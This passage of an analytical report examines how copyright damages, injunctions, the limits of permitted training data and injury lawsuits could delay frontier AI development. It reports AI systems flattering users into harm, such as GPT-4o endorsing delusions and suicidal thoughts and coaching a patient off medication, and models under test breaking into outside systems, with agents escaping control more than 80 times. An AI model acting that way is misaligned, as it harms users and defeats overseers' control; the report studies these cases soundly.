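Copyright owners who registered their works in time can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. The Copyright Act sets a range of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Courts can reduce the award to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was illegal. The award depends on the number of works, so a developer doesn't owe more statutory damages for a book in one suit because it trained ten models on it instead of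 one.

The table applies this range to the 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement. It compares each total with Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2025 (just under $9 billion) and its cash and equivalents in June 2026 ($112.4 billion).

| Amount per book | Total | Share of annualized revenue, November 2025 | Share of cash, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $0.36 billion | 4% | 0.3% |
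| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion | 17% | 1.3% |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | 161% | 13% |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $72.3 billion | 803% | 64% |

The settlement paid about four times the ordinary minimum damages and 2% of the maximum for willful infringement. The court awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 per book before other costs. Authors may have to share that with their publishers.

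The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 482,000 books in the settlement could not have produced that much, even at the maximum award of $150,000 each. A jury would have had to award the maximum for more than 1.3 million works to reach $200 billion.

In 2025 even the ordinary maximum could have ruined Anthropic, since it exceeded a year and a half of revenue. By the summer of 2026 the company could have paid it from cash. A damages award therefore threatens a developer much more early in its growth, and slow litigation helps companies that grow quickly. If Anthropic had instead taken the whole $14.5 billion from a $40 billion annual computing budget, it would have bought 36% less computing that year. By the earlier formula, that is a temporary delay of about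 four months if computing grows fourfold a year.

OpenAI could face a larger bill. At the minimum of $750 each, 10.8 million articles would cost it $8.1 billion, about a quarter of what it spent in 2025. At the willful maximum of $150,000 each, the total would be $1.6 trillion, which no developer could pay. But the articles may not all qualify, and the Copyright Act counts the parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated each day's newspaper as a compilation of 100 articles, the 10.8 million articles would count as 108,000 works. The minimum would then fall to $81 million and the willful maximum to $16.2 billion. The ruling on what counts as a work could matter more to OpenAI than the jury's view of its behavior.

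Very large claims also encourage settlement, because a developer will pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous verdict. Anthropic paid to settle even though it had won on training. In a separate suit, music publishers alleged that Anthropic and its chief executive had infringed the lyrics of over 20,000 songs, with damages of up to $3 billion if the infringement was willful. A judge dismissed those claims in November but let the publishers try again, according to *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026).

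### Orders against future training

Damages compensate for past copying. To restrict future training, an owner needs an injunction, and winning the case doesn't guarantee one. The Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case that courts also apply to copyright, requires the owner to show that it would suffer irreparable harm and that money would not be enough. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

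Music publishers asked for such an order early in their suit against Anthropic. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar the company from training future models on their lyrics while the case continued. She rejected the argument that training irreparably harmed their licensing market, as Brittain (2025) reported. The publishers' own evidence showed that the market for training licenses had grown during the lawsuit. Lee also worried about the order's scope. The suit named 500 works, but the order could have covered "hundreds of thousands" of songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers ‘remain very confident’ of winning Anthropic case*.

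Anthropic agreed to maintain safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics. This protects the songs from one kind of copying by changing the product, but it doesn't restrict training.

Lee refused an injunction while the fair-use question was still open, so her refusal is weak evidence of what she would order if Anthropic lost. Licensing deals help copyright owners prove market harm, but by her reasoning they also suggest that money can compensate the owners, which makes an injunction harder to get. In Kadrey, Chhabria dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology, and expected companies to find a way to pay.

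An injunction might also cover too little to slow anyone. Suppose a court barred a developer from using the 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement. At 100,000 words each, they would contain about 48 billion words, or 64 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) at four tokens for every three words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the books would make up about 0.4% of a dataset that size. Books may improve a model more than their share of the text suggests, but the developer could start the next training run without them. A much broader order, covering every work whose owner had not consented, could force developers to rebuild most of their training data.

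### Withdrawing or retraining a model

A court could also order a developer to stop using a model it has already trained. The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. In its 2023 lawsuit, the New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. A court can order this if it finds that a model itself contains infringing copies or is used to reproduce them. The Munich court's reasoning would support such a finding for memorized text, while the London court's reasoning would count against it.

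American regulators have forced companies to delete models for reasons other than copyright. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Everalbum's software was worth far less than a frontier model. A judge deciding whether to order the deletion of a frontier model would have to consider the hardship to the millions of people and businesses that rely on ChatGPT or Claude, and might well order a royalty instead.

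The effect of an order to withdraw a model would depend largely on its deadline. If a developer had twelve months to comply and already planned to replace the model within six, it could leave the disputed works out of the replacement and avoid any interruption. With thirty days, it would have to settle, win a stay from an appeals court or take the product offline. Even if it took the product offline, it would keep its chips, staff and methods, and could use the computing that had served customers to train the replacement sooner.

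An order that also covered a model's successors would do more harm. Developers sometimes build a new model by continuing to train an old one, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. A judge who treated all of these successors as infringing could set a developer back by several model generations. Tracing them would be difficult, and no American court has yet issued such an order for a frontier model.

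## Whether licensed, public-domain and synthetic data can replace contested data

If a court barred a developer from training on any work without its owner's permission, the developer could still use public-domain and openly licensed works, along with text it had licensed or produced itself. It could probably build a capable model from these, but some months later, and the model would know less about recent events and everyday life.

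### The supply of permitted text

Recent models whose makers publish the figure, such as DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025). Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, which probably holds over 100 trillion tokens (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Few web pages carry an open license. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons pages and checked the largest sites by hand. After cleaning, they had 58 gigabytes, or about 15 billion tokens.

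Most permitted text therefore comes from elsewhere. Langlais and colleagues collected public-domain and openly licensed works in many languages. Kandpal and colleagues combined 30 mostly English sources into the Common Pile. In *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz relied mainly on government records and company filings. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford used English texts from before 1931, which are in the public domain in the United States.

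| Collection | Tokens | Largest contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | Government records, old books and newspapers, research papers, code |
| KL3M | 1.35 trillion | Company filings with the US securities regulator (72%) |
| Common Pile, after filtering | about 0.46 trillion | Patents (36%), research papers, code |
| Pre-1931 English text | 0.26 trillion, perhaps over 1 trillion later | Books, newspapers, journals, case law |

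The four collections would total about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 13% to 34% of what recent models used, if the pre-1931 collection reached 1 trillion and none of them overlapped. They do overlap, for example in patents and court decisions. But a developer can train on the same text more than once, and three passes over 4.8 trillion tokens would match the low end of recent training runs, though a fifth of the text would be company filings.

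The total also depends on what counts as permission. Wikipedia's license requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms. Kandpal and colleagues accept such text, but Bommarito and colleagues exclude it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch collection, also excludes it, on the assumption that a trained model may be an adaptation of its training data. Excluding Wikimedia's sites and the question-and-answer site StackExchange would remove 22% of the tokens in the Common Pile's training mix. Bommarito and colleagues also say that Common Corpus contains a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material.

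Books could add a useful amount of training data. Anthropic's pirated library held more than 7 million books. At 37,000 to 100,000 words each, that many books would supply roughly 0.3 to 0.9 trillion tokens. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy and scan books, but under the stricter order assumed here, it would also need licenses.

News archives add very little by volume. If the 10.8 million articles in the OpenAI case average 800 words, they contain about 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. They are valuable for their reporting, which open collections mostly lack. The Common Pile contains only about 60 million tokens of openly licensed news.

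### Models trained on permitted text

Kandpal and colleagues tested the Common Pile by training two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared these with models of the same size trained on as much unlicensed text. The table gives percentage scores for some of these models and for a newer one trained on far more text. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval measures the share of programming problems solved at least once in ten attempts.

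| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

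Comma matches older competing models overall and does well on code, which programmers often publish under open licenses. It does badly on HellaSwag, probably because familiarity with blogs, hobbies and sports helps on that test. Qwen3 outperforms Comma, but it also had at least 18 times as much training data, so the gap doesn't measure how much using only permitted text hurts performance. Results like Comma's could weaken a developer's claim that it needs to copy, and that claim was also a weak point for ROSS.

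A smaller experiment by Kandpal and colleagues better isolates the effect of the data. They trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on permitted text scored 40.8 on average, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, scored 43.7. The two were about equal on science and exam questions, but the FineWeb model did much better on everyday reasoning.

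Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, narrowed the gap by adding synthetic exercises in mathematics, code and reasoning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, repeating data from a 211-billion-token collection. It scored close to models trained on two leading web collections, though the best web-trained model still scored higher. But their collection included some government websites on the theory that copying them is fair use, and an order requiring permission might not allow that copying.

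Levine and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text, and trained an identical model on the web dataset FineWeb with the same amount of computing. Talkie performed similarly on core language and number tasks but worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the overall gap. Some of the rest probably comes from scanning errors. In a separate test, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine-scanned text as from human transcriptions, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Better scanning could therefore make public-domain books considerably more useful for training without any new licenses.

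The National Library of Norway led a direct test of how publishers' books and newspapers affect language models. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 40 billion words without these works or 82 billion words with them, and gave both the same amount of training. Models trained with the books and newspapers tended to perform better, although the larger set also contained more foreign-language text. When the researchers added narrower categories of works, fiction seemed to make the model worse. The tests covered skills such as translation, summarizing and factual knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how well a model writes stories.

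These experiments are small by frontier standards, and the shortage of permitted text gets worse with scale. Moderate repetition of permitted text can supply the 1 trillion tokens used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, but not the 30 trillion that some other model might need. Comma's 2-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think this hurt its performance. In the MixtureVitae experiment, the best web-trained model overtook the permitted-text model on MMLU only after about 260 billion tokens, so a shorter run would not have shown the web-trained model's advantage. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* adds that such benchmarks give little indication of how useful Comma is.

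A developer could respond by training a larger model on less text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer with a third of the usual text could train a model three times as large with the same compute. The larger model would learn more from each token, but would cost about three times as much to run.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers make synthetic data by asking a model to write it. They usually start from a seed, such as an encyclopedia article or a mathematics problem, and ask the model to rephrase it, turn it into questions and answers, or invent similar problems. They then use another model or a program to remove poor results, and train on the rest.

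Repeated training on a model's own output can cause model collapse, because each round loses some of the rarer material. Suppose one text in a collection of 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model trained on the collection writes 1,000 new texts, mentioning the fact at the same average rate. The chance that none of the new texts mentions it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the new texts, it cannot recover the fact. After five rounds, about 73% of facts this rare would be gone. Errors also accumulate, since each model learns its predecessor's mistakes.

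Keeping the original collection in every round of training prevents most of this damage, because facts remain available even if a model stops mentioning them. Outside checks also help, such as a program that rejects wrong sums before they reach the next model. Synthetic data can therefore extend a permitted collection, but rephrasing old texts won't add information about later events such as the 2026 elections.

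A model trained on the whole web could write such an account, but it would have learned from contested works. Kandpal and colleagues excluded all model-written text for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues accepted it if both the seed and the model had permissive licenses. But a permissive license on a model doesn't show that its developer had permission to use the training data.

Developers find it hard to avoid using such models. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, so the finished chatbot depends on Claude even though its original training text predates 1931. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose makers barred frontier models from writing its training replies, but an audit of an earlier version still found lines that Claude had rewritten. The paper also argues that a model is not a copy of its training data, but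 calls this "a position, not a settled legal question".

Contracts can also restrict the use of synthetic data. *Multi-SFT* (2026) notes that many openly licensed datasets contain text from commercial models whose terms forbid using it to train competitors. In its tests, half a million examples written without those models trained chatbots about as well in English and better in four other languages. Such terms don't stop a frontier developer from using its own models' output. Copyright law might stop it, if a court extended its order to everything those models had written. The London ruling that a model is not an infringing copy would make so broad an order harder to justify, at least for new text that doesn't resemble any protected work.

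### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs less copied text because the model produces most of its own training material. A developer can take openly licensed software, delete a function, ask the model to replace it and reward the attempts that pass the software's own tests. A similar method works for mathematics when a program can check the answer or the proof. The developer needs problems and a way to check solutions, but nobody has to write the solutions first.

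Some of the problems may be under copyright. Langlais and colleagues report that the website Hugging Face removed MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, after a copyright complaint. Developers can write new problems or generate them by computer, which is much easier than replacing a newspaper archive.

The method still depends on earlier training, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, the chance is only 1%. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text 100 attempts at each Python problem in a set, with examples to learn from. The models produced only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Training on modern open-source code would remove much of that handicap, so coding is probably one of the abilities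 a copyright order would harm least.

Books and journalism matter more where no program can check the answer. To answer a question about a recent court case or a local scandal, a model must have read about it or look it up, and looking it up may also require a license. *Mimir* (2026), which presents two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters trained on permissible data, warns that they may know little about subjects missing from that data. Books also help models handle long documents. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models trained for long texts predicted language less well without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. For history, biography and political analysis, a developer can hire experts to write and grade answers, but this costs far more per answer than an automatic check.

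### The likely loss

The earlier price formula can convert a loss of training efficiency into a delay. If permitted data made computing 70% as productive, a developer whose computing grows fourfold a year would fall about three months behind. The developer would fall six months behind if computing were half as productive, and a year behind if it were a quarter as productive.

A developer that could still use its existing models to write and grade data would probably lose three to six months. If the order also covered those models' output, six to twelve months seems more likely. The delay would be shorter in mathematics and programming, and longer in knowledge of current events and culture. Licenses for the most useful books and news archives would reduce it. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they assume that extra computing can make up for worse data. If the shortage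 of text instead limited what models could learn, the delay would grow for as long as the order lasted.

A developer could test this by training pairs of models with, for example, 7, 30 and 100 billion parameters. One model in each pair would use the developer's normal data and the other only permitted text, including synthetic text from models that had themselves trained only on permitted text. Both would get the same computing and reinforcement learning. A third version could add synthetic text from an existing frontier model, to show how much the legal status of that text matters. The developer would then estimate how much more computing the permitted-text models needed to match the others, on long professional tasks as well as exams. If they needed about 1.5 times as much at every size, the order would delay the developer by three to four months. If the multiple rose steadily with size,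 the delay for a frontier model would be longer than an estimate from any of the small experiments.

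## Whether injury lawsuits reach training or only products

A copyright owner can sue only over copying, but a person injured by a model can challenge almost anything the developer did to produce it, including how the developer trained and tested it. By December 2026, families and states had filed more than two dozen injury and consumer protection suits against OpenAI. AI companies have so far restricted children's access, added alerts for parents and withdrawn one model. None of these suits has led to a court order that limits training, though several states are now asking for one.

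### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine and a man who follows the advice ends up in hospital. He would argue that a company offering health answers to the public owes its users reasonable care (duty), that it skipped a test a careful developer would have run (breach), that he would not have taken the dose otherwise (causation), and that he now has medical bills (damage). The company would probably contest causation most strongly, because he chose to follow the advice and ignore the label.

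Product liability concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. A claimant can win by showing that a defective design or missing warning caused the injury, in some states even if the maker was careful. In California, a claimant who shows that a design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This considerably helps claimants suing a developer whose methods are secret.

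These rules cover products but not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information. If courts agree that ChatGPT is a service, claimants will have to rely more on negligence.

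### The chatbot cases

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, describes hers as the first suit to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot. She blamed the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages or provide a way to report problems.

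In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She distinguished defects in the app's features, which product liability could cover, from the ideas and expressions in its messages. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. National Law Review says she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both descriptions are defensible, because she decided only that Garcia could continue with claims about the app's design. The parties settled in January 2026, before Garcia had to prove a defect. By then, Character Technologies had barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters.

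A California judge used a similar distinction in June 2026 to uphold a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the young plaintiff regardless of what other people posted there, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. A social media company can change how it ranks posts without writing any of them, but a chatbot's design determines what it writes.

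#### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and failed to disengage. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company has since added parental controls, including alerts when a child discusses self-harm. It acknowledges that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, an admission that may help the Raines show that the design was at fault.

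#### The coordinated cases over GPT-4o

In February 2026 a San Francisco court began handling twelve suits against OpenAI together, including the Raines'. Five of the eight cases in the motion that led to this involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, expects three suits it filed in October to join them. Two of the new claimants survived what they describe as psychosis brought on by ChatGPT.

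The families mainly allege "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI built GPT-4o to please users so much that it endorsed delusions and suicidal thoughts. They also say the company rushed its safety testing. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still pursuing their cases in December.

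#### The epilepsy case

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that GPT-4o produced a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. They say ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

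The family's lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one for prescriptions. OpenAI's own document thus gives them evidence that a safer design was feasible. Its use in the lawsuit also gives other developers a reason to publish less about their rules. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model.

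| Case | Alleged defect | Remedy sought | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | No age confirmation or reporting tools | Damages, design changes, possible deletion of models | Minors barred from open-ended chats |
| Raine | Failure to end harmful conversations | Damages, age checks, parental controls, automatic cut-offs | Parental controls and alerts |
| Coordinated cases | Excessive agreement with users, rushed testing | Damages and design changes | GPT-4o withdrawn from the consumer app |
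| Wan | No firm limit on prescription advice | Damages | None known; model already withdrawn |

### Changes to products and changes to training

All the changes in the table are product changes. The lawsuits may not have caused them, since the companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators. OpenAI lost no frontier capability by withdrawing GPT-4o because it already had better models.

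The claim about sycophancy comes closest to reaching training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements. The company traced the problem to a training reward based on users' approval and reversed the update four days later, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The Raines sued four months after the reversal, so their suit can't have caused it. But the episode shows that a successful claim about sycophancy could require a different reward in the last stages of training. A firm rule on prescriptions would probably also require either some retraining on examples of the right refusal or a filter outside the model.

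An injury suit can change how a company trains a model without slowing the company down. The changes take far less computing than building a new model, and a developer can make them in the refinement it already does before each release. If judges required months of testing before each release, the testing would delay products more than research.

A leading developer can also afford the damages. If 100 families each won $20 million, the $2 billion total would be about 6% of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

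### Requests to delete models or stop training

The possible remedies in Garcia's complaint included deleting models that the company had developed with improperly obtained data, including data from children. The case settled before any ruling on that remedy.

The Federal Trade Commission has obtained the deletion of algorithms before, in the Everalbum case and again in 2022, when WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. Both companies had obtained the data improperly, so the agency did not have to show that their software had injured anyone. A proposed class action filed in October 2026 accuses OpenAI of acquiring children's data, which makes it a more natural route to deletion than a wrongful death suit.

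State attorneys general have asked for limits on future models. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the court for a temporary injunction on September 28. One of the state's six requests would bar the company from developing any AI model without guardrails and approval from an independent third party (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

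On October 14, eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of their complaints concern children and misleading safety claims, but Iowa added a separate count about tests of autonomous agents. Hindustan Times reports in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* that the states want to prevent OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Arkansas also wants to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

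A court that granted one of these requests in full would directly restrict frontier training, but only at one company. Florida's request relies on a law that makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware, in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, doubts that such an order would have force elsewhere. If it had none, OpenAI could offer less to Floridians and still train its next model in Texas.

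On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying systems more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Such an order would amount to a court-imposed pause at the leading American developers.

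The nonprofits have to show that they lost something themselves. They claim that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss in a suit by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits' claim to standing is plausible. They will have a much harder time persuading a trial judge to define "more capable" and freeze an industry under a law about unfair business practices.

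### Harm before release

When models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026, they harmed outsiders before any release.

An organization that suffered such an intrusion could sue for negligence and claim the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The developer would struggle to deny that it should have isolated a model it was testing for hacking ability. But American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses that don't stem from physical injury or property damage. Laws against computer intrusion could cover these losses, but many require intent, and a developer could argue that it meant only to run a test. Product liability is hard to apply because the developer had not yet sold the model to anyone.

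People whose data a model exposed could also sue if they could prove that the exposure harmed them. But an organization may prefer to settle privately to avoid publicity about its weak security.

A state doesn't need to show that it was injured. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion until it could keep them under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that unsafe development, training and testing are a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a large number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he calls the July intrusion "entirely foreseeable".

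California law also bars an AI developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofits cite this law in their suit. A developer can still dispute that it was careless or that its conduct caused the loss.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named companies, or $5 billion if it counted one per misled user and there were a million of them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated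 Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The injunction could matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge could order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He also thought the evidence OpenAI has to hand over could give a fuller account of what happened. An order to improve isolation and monitoring before testing resumed would delay further training, because developers need tests to guide it. The delay would probably last weeks or months, as OpenAI's voluntary pauses did, unless the judge set a standard the company could not meet.

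### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Ordinary damages are a poor deterrent against a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller injury that could have been much worse, to account for the larger risk the developer took. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would also treat work on advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a developer would pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful.

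A simplified version of his calculation is:

punitive award = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) / chance of a smaller, related injury that leads to a successful suit

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $500 million. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller, related accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $10 billion for the developer's expected payment to match that loss. Making the model safer would lower the expected payment, so the developer would have a reason to act before training or testing a dangerous model, without a regulator telling it how.

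The claimant has to show that the injury came from the same kind of failure that could cause a disaster. A chatbot's bad medical advice is weak evidence of the risk that an agent will escape human control, while an intrusion during testing is much closer to that kind of failure. The jury would also need a figure for the chance of disaster, and experts disagree enormously about it. In the example, lowering the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the award from $10 billion to $1 billion.

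**Constitutional limits.** In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. If the smaller accident caused $20 million in ordinary damages, a ninefold punitive award would be $180 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $9 million for a risk worth $500 million. Weil's proposal would therefore need the Court to accept a new legal justification, and might also need legislation.

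**Insolvency.** Anthropic could have paid a $10 billion award from its cash in June 2026, but a start-up could not. For a riskier model, with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the award in the example would be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt any developer. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would examine the risk in advance.

The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, because if a model behaves well until it causes a disaster, nobody can sue in time to prevent it. The intrusions of 2026 weaken this objection because they showed that failures of control can harm outsiders on a modest scale. The victims still have to sue and refuse a quiet settlement.

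If courts adopted Weil's approach, its effect on AI capability would depend mainly on how dangerous they believed frontier models to be. An expected cost of $500 million is about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 spending and would barely slow the company. An expected cost of $50 billion, from a 1 in 100 risk, would exceed its total spending that year, and a rational company would postpone the model until it could reduce the risk.

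### Insurers' exclusions

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that isn't insured against a chatbot's mistakes may decide not to offer the chatbot, and a small developer may lose customers as a result. Leading developers can pay ordinary claims from their own funds, so losing insurance would raise their costs but would not stop a training run.

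A law that made insurance a condition of training could act as a ban, depending on how much cover it required. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told regulators in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry combined might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers could not underwrite one, no company could comply with a law that required full cover. If the law required $10 billion of cover, a rich developer could probably buy it or set the money aside, and would continue training.

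### New liability statutes and shields

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so European claimants should no longer have to argue about whether a chatbot counts as one. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but it applies only to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It does not apply to a model that a company is still testing in-house, because that model is not yet on the market.

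In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Congress could also shield developers by overriding state liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offers a narrower shield. It would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish technical documentation and the specifications that govern the models' behavior. The bill would reward the kind of disclosure that Wan's parents are using against OpenAI, but it would not have blocked their suit, because their daughter was using ChatGPT without a doctor.

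## Whether opponents can be paid to stop opposing

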